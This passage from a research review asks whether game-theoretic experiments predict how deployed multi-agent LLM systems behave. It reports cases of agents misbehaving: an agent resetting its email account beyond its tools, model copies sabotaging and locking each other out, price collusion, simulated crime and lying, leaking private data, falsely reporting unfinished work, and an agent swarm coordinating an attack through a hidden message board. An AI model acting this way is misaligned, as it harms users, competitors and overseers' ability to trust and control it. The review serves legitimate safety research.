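The LLM agents in the previous section were told how many others were playing, which actions they could take and usually what each action would earn. An agent that edits a company's software or answers its email may know none of this. A forecast based on an agent's behaviour in games could therefore be wrong in deployment even if the researchers measured that behaviour accurately.

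### What a payoff table leaves out

A payoff table lists every action in advance, but agents that can use tools and write programs may do things nobody thought to list. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe an agent called Ash that promised a researcher it would keep a secret. The researcher, who was not Ash's owner, later asked it to delete the email about the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher twice approved a more drastic step, Ash reset its whole email account and lost access to its mail. A game with only the actions "tell" and "keep quiet" would not have included that outcome.

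Deployed agents can also talk to each other, which can go wrong even when they all want the same thing. In a test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and the four agents' facts combined favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Knowing the agents' motivations would not have helped predict these results.

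The payoffs may be unclear too. Someone who asks an agent to buy shoes also cares about size and price, so the agent's ranking of outcomes depends on what it infers from the request. Agents also may not know about each other, whereas Harsanyi's players know they have opponents but are unsure what those opponents want. If an agent finds its work reversed, the cause might be a bug, an attacker or another agent with different instructions.

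### Three copies of a model with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested that last situation. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model each had to translate the same program, which ran on a shared machine, into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

The three copies count as differently motivated agents because their instructions made them rank the outcomes differently. One ranked a finished version in Rust highest, while the others preferred TypeScript or Go. They shared a decision rule because they ran on the same model, but no outcome could satisfy all three instructions. Comparing episodes with different models shows how much the result depends on how agents pursue conflicting aims.

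With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with each other's programs, disguised their own and tried to shut each other out. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

| Ending | Definition |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent stop taking part |
| Truce | All the agents agree on a way to end the conflict |
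| Not settled | The conflict continues until time runs out |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The gap is too large to be explained by chance. With 120 episodes, the margin of error for a share near 50% is about nine percentage points, and Mythos 5's truce rate was at least 48 points higher than either older model's. But all the episodes used the same task, so they don't show how the models would handle other disputes, such as one over a budget.

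The episodes counted as truces include some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview in which one agent first locked the others out, then reversed this and made peace. Counting episodes with any lockout might rank the models differently. A truce also did not satisfy every user, since at most one could get the language they had asked for.

### Why some models made peace

A simple game shows why a truce was worth having. Suppose each of the three agents values finishing in its own language at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If they agree to a fair contest, each can expect 1/3. If equally strong agents fight and half of all fights never end, each can expect only 1/6. An agent should fight only if it thinks its chance of winning by force is above 1/3.

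An agent that also cares about the service has more reason to settle. If it values a working version in another language at 1/2, the contest is worth 2/3 to it. It should fight only if its chance of winning is above 2/3, assuming a failed attempt leaves the service unusable.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to compare how fast the program ran in each language, and the losers conceded. But they still competed over the rules of the contest. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

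To find such a deal, the agents first have to realise that the others have instructions of their own. Anthropic suspects this explains much of the difference between models. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals and kept escalating. In Harsanyi's terms, they put too much probability on the others being a hostile type. Anthropic also thinks it matters whether a model will stop and ask a human when its orders conflict with someone else's. Greater capability alone might make things worse, because a more capable agent can lock the others out sooner.

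These explanations are plausible but untested. Anthropic could test the first by telling the agents at the start that two colleagues have incompatible instructions. If Opus 4.6 then made truces about as often as Mythos 5, its main problem would have been failing to understand the situation.

### What simple games predicted

Anthropic's other experiments were closer to textbook games. In one, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. This is a social dilemma, so a simple game predicts overuse, but not how much. The agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A modeller who had assumed one or two requests per minute from each agent would have correctly predicted overuse but underestimated it by a factor of hundreds.

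In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. Backward reasoning predicts defection near a known end, but most game-theoretic models treat the players' errors and random choices as independent. If four players each picked one of 20 rounds at random to start defecting, all four would pick the same round only once in 8,000 games. Copies of one AI model are much more alike than that, and in another experiment 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a software project the same name. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more because their contexts will differ, though still less than people do.

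Agents can also avoid a dilemma instead of cooperating or defecting. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely by staying out of each other's files. Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its work accepted. Both approaches prevent conflict, but only Sonnet 5's would work on a task that agents can't divide.

### Collusion between pricing agents

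Anthropic also had three to eight agents with identical costs compete on price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even when they could not talk, they matched each other's public prices to the penny.

If sellers of identical goods meet only once, theory predicts that competition will push prices down to cost. If they meet repeatedly, the folk theorem allows a wide range of prices, from low to high. A simple game would therefore have shown that collusion was possible, but not that it would occur.

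*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, published in the *American Economic Review*, studied simple pricing programs that used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The programs consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it by temporarily lowering theirs, then gradually returned to high prices.

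*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models reach high prices much faster, because they need no such training. Small changes in the instructions changed prices greatly. To find out why, the researchers replaced some agents' written reasoning with passages about avoiding price wars taken from other sessions, and prices rose substantially. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2. A study of two-seller markets published by Stanford Computational Antitrust (2026) also found that language models kept prices high without instructions to do so.

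### Markets with more than one model

Most of these experiments gave every seller the same algorithm. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed inexpensive models from four providers in markets with four sellers. Lee tested 11 market compositions, running each 20 times for 200 rounds. The collusion index below is 0% when sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% when they earn the monopoly profit. The third column averages the results from single-model markets for the models in each mixture.

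| Sellers | Collusion index | Forecast by averaging | Runs with settled prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini only | 72% | | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | | 14 |
| GPT only | −15% | | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% | 3 |
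| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 40% | 5 |

Anthropic's pricing result agrees with the first row, but the table shows that it doesn't hold for language models in general. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price. GPT's score was negative because its sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that they lost customers, not because they competed hard.

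The theory of repeated games explains why collusion was possible in all these markets. At the monopoly price, each seller earns about 0.20 per round. A seller that undercuts the others can earn at most about 0.36 in one round, then 0.08 per round if they respond with competitive prices. Undercutting therefore earns less than colluding if each round has more than about a 56% chance of being followed by another. This calculation is the same for every model, so it can't explain why Claude colluded and DeepSeek often didn't.

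In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all four sellers ignored obvious gains and stayed at their opening price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Under Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 16 times as much in that round. This resembles the payments at zero risk in the previous section, where agents also stuck to a habit that earned them nothing.

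In the mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and usually raised the price at which the market settled, but DeepSeek priced a few cents lower and earned more. Someone who correctly forecast the market price could still have been wrong about which seller would profit most.

Lee's tests show that the Claude and Gemini markets differed from the DeepSeek and GPT markets by more than chance would explain. The effects of mixing models are less certain. In the market with Gemini and GPT, mixing lowered the index by 30 points in the first ten runs and raised it by 43 in the next ten. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, only the drop in the market with one of each model remained significant, and only on one of two tests.

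### Ten agents in a simulated town

The Emergence World simulations give agents much more freedom than a pricing game. Emergence AI, a startup, created a town where agents could use more than 120 tools, post in public and vote on laws. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared five worlds of ten agents each over 15 days. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

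All ten agents survived in the Claude world, and none committed a crime. All ten also survived in the Gemini world, where violence and arson continued throughout. Every agent in the Grok world died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but also died out. Only three agents survived in the mixed world.

The researchers ran each world several times and found the same broad outcome each time, but they report figures for only one representative run per world and make no statistical claims about how the models rank. A consistent difference between models is harder to attribute to chance when there are more runs. Suppose they had run the Claude and Grok worlds three times each, and all the Grok worlds had collapsed but none of the Claude worlds had. If the model made no difference, three collapses among six worlds would all fall in the Grok worlds one time in 20. With five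 runs each and the same pattern, the chance would be one in 252.

Akkil and colleagues also argue that agents change their behaviour depending on which other agents are around them. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world but only 0.4% in the mixed world. Better-behaved neighbours could explain the difference, but the comparison is between three agents in one world and ten in another that collapsed early. Although thousands of actions were recorded, they aren't independent, because one fight can set off many others, and they come from only two worlds. Agents running the same model also behaved very differently. The three Gemini agents in the mixed world committed 114, 102 and 3 crimes.

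The ranking also depends on what the researchers count. The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases in which agents lied about having run out of credits. An automated classifier flagged many more statements in other worlds as deceptive, but the researchers could confirm only 12 of its 28 flags in the mixed world.

Emergence released a second simulation in September 2026. In *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, Barkley (2026) describes a 16-day trial with seven worlds, in which agents faced events such as phishing attacks. The agents believed false reports from each other and voted to "kill" another agent. Barkley mentions no repeated runs, so we can't use this account to separate the effects of the attacks or the models from chance.

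### Cases that show what is possible

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran a two-week study, led from Northeastern University, in which 20 researchers tried to make six AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, stored memories and control of their own machines. In 11 case studies, agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information and reported work as finished when it wasn't. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail.

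The researchers aimed to prove that a failure can happen, and one example is enough for that. The study can't show whether one model is safer than another, because the four agents that used Kimi K2.5 and the two that used Claude Opus 4.6 had different owners and faced different attacks. People also prompted most of the agents' actions, so the cases reveal less about what agents do to each other when left alone.

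In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI researchers disclosed in August 2026. A swarm of OpenAI agents coordinated the attack through a hidden message board. Some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue, so a forecast that treated the agents as independent could have underestimated the risk of a large attack.

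### Better models of tool-using agents

A modeller forecasting such systems needs enough complete runs to see rare outcomes. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, a set of 20 runs will miss it 36% of the time, but a set of 120 will almost always include it. Running one simulation for longer is a poor substitute. When Lee divided the later part of each run into 50-round stretches, differences between runs accounted for 75% to 99% of the variation in collusion, and a market that started collusive usually stayed that way.

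The modeller should also vary the mix of AI models. Four models can fill four places in 35 ways, and Lee tested 11 of them. The untested mixtures include every market where three sellers share a model and the fourth uses another, as happens when a single firm changes its supplier. Lee's results suggest that averaging the outcomes of single-model markets would not reliably predict the outcomes of untested mixtures.

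An average can also describe an outcome that never occurs. The Gemini markets had an average index of 72%, but 16 of the 20 runs came close to monopoly profits and the other four were stuck at 3.00. Researchers should publish the result of every run, or at least how many ended each way. For experiments like Anthropic's, they should also report what happened during each run, so that readers can tell a peaceful truce from one that followed a lockout.

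A forecast also needs to state which model version, instructions and tools it covers, and who controls the agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) limits its advice to systems where one organisation configures every agent. It recommends testing in stages, from simulation to limited use, and checking each stage against observed data. Staged testing would help with the conflict over programming languages if one company ran all three agents. It would help less if the agents belonged to rival firms, because no firm could test the others' agents beforehand.

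### Records that would settle the question

Incident reports can't show whether laboratory games predict how deployed agents behave, because the reports leave out encounters in which nothing went wrong. Researchers would also need logs of ordinary encounters. For each encounter, the log should record the model versions, instructions and permissions, what each agent could see of the others, what the agents did, how the encounter ended and whether a person stepped in.

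Long-running projects already produce part of this record. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, where agents with their own computers, a group chat and email work towards shared goals. Researchers can use such a record to study how behaviour changes over months, but they can't tell from a single village what a different mix of agents would have done.

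Researchers can compare organisations that adopt or replace agents at different times. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that in local markets with two competitors, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which collusion requires a partner that responds. The stations' software may not have resembled an LLM agent, but researchers could use the same method when a provider replaces a model on a fixed date.

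Before opening the logs, researchers should use laboratory results to forecast how often each mixture of agents will end in conflict, collusion or a request for human help. They should compare these forecasts with simpler ones based only on the task and the agents' permissions. If serious conflicts are rare, this comparison will need a lot of data. To reliably tell a 1% rate from a 2% rate, researchers would need about 2,300 independent encounters for each mixture, and more if many came from the same few companies.

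It would be worth measuring how agents play simple games before deployment, at least for similar tasks, if the laboratory forecasts were more accurate than the simpler ones. If the simpler forecasts did just as well, an operator would learn more from checking what the agents can do.
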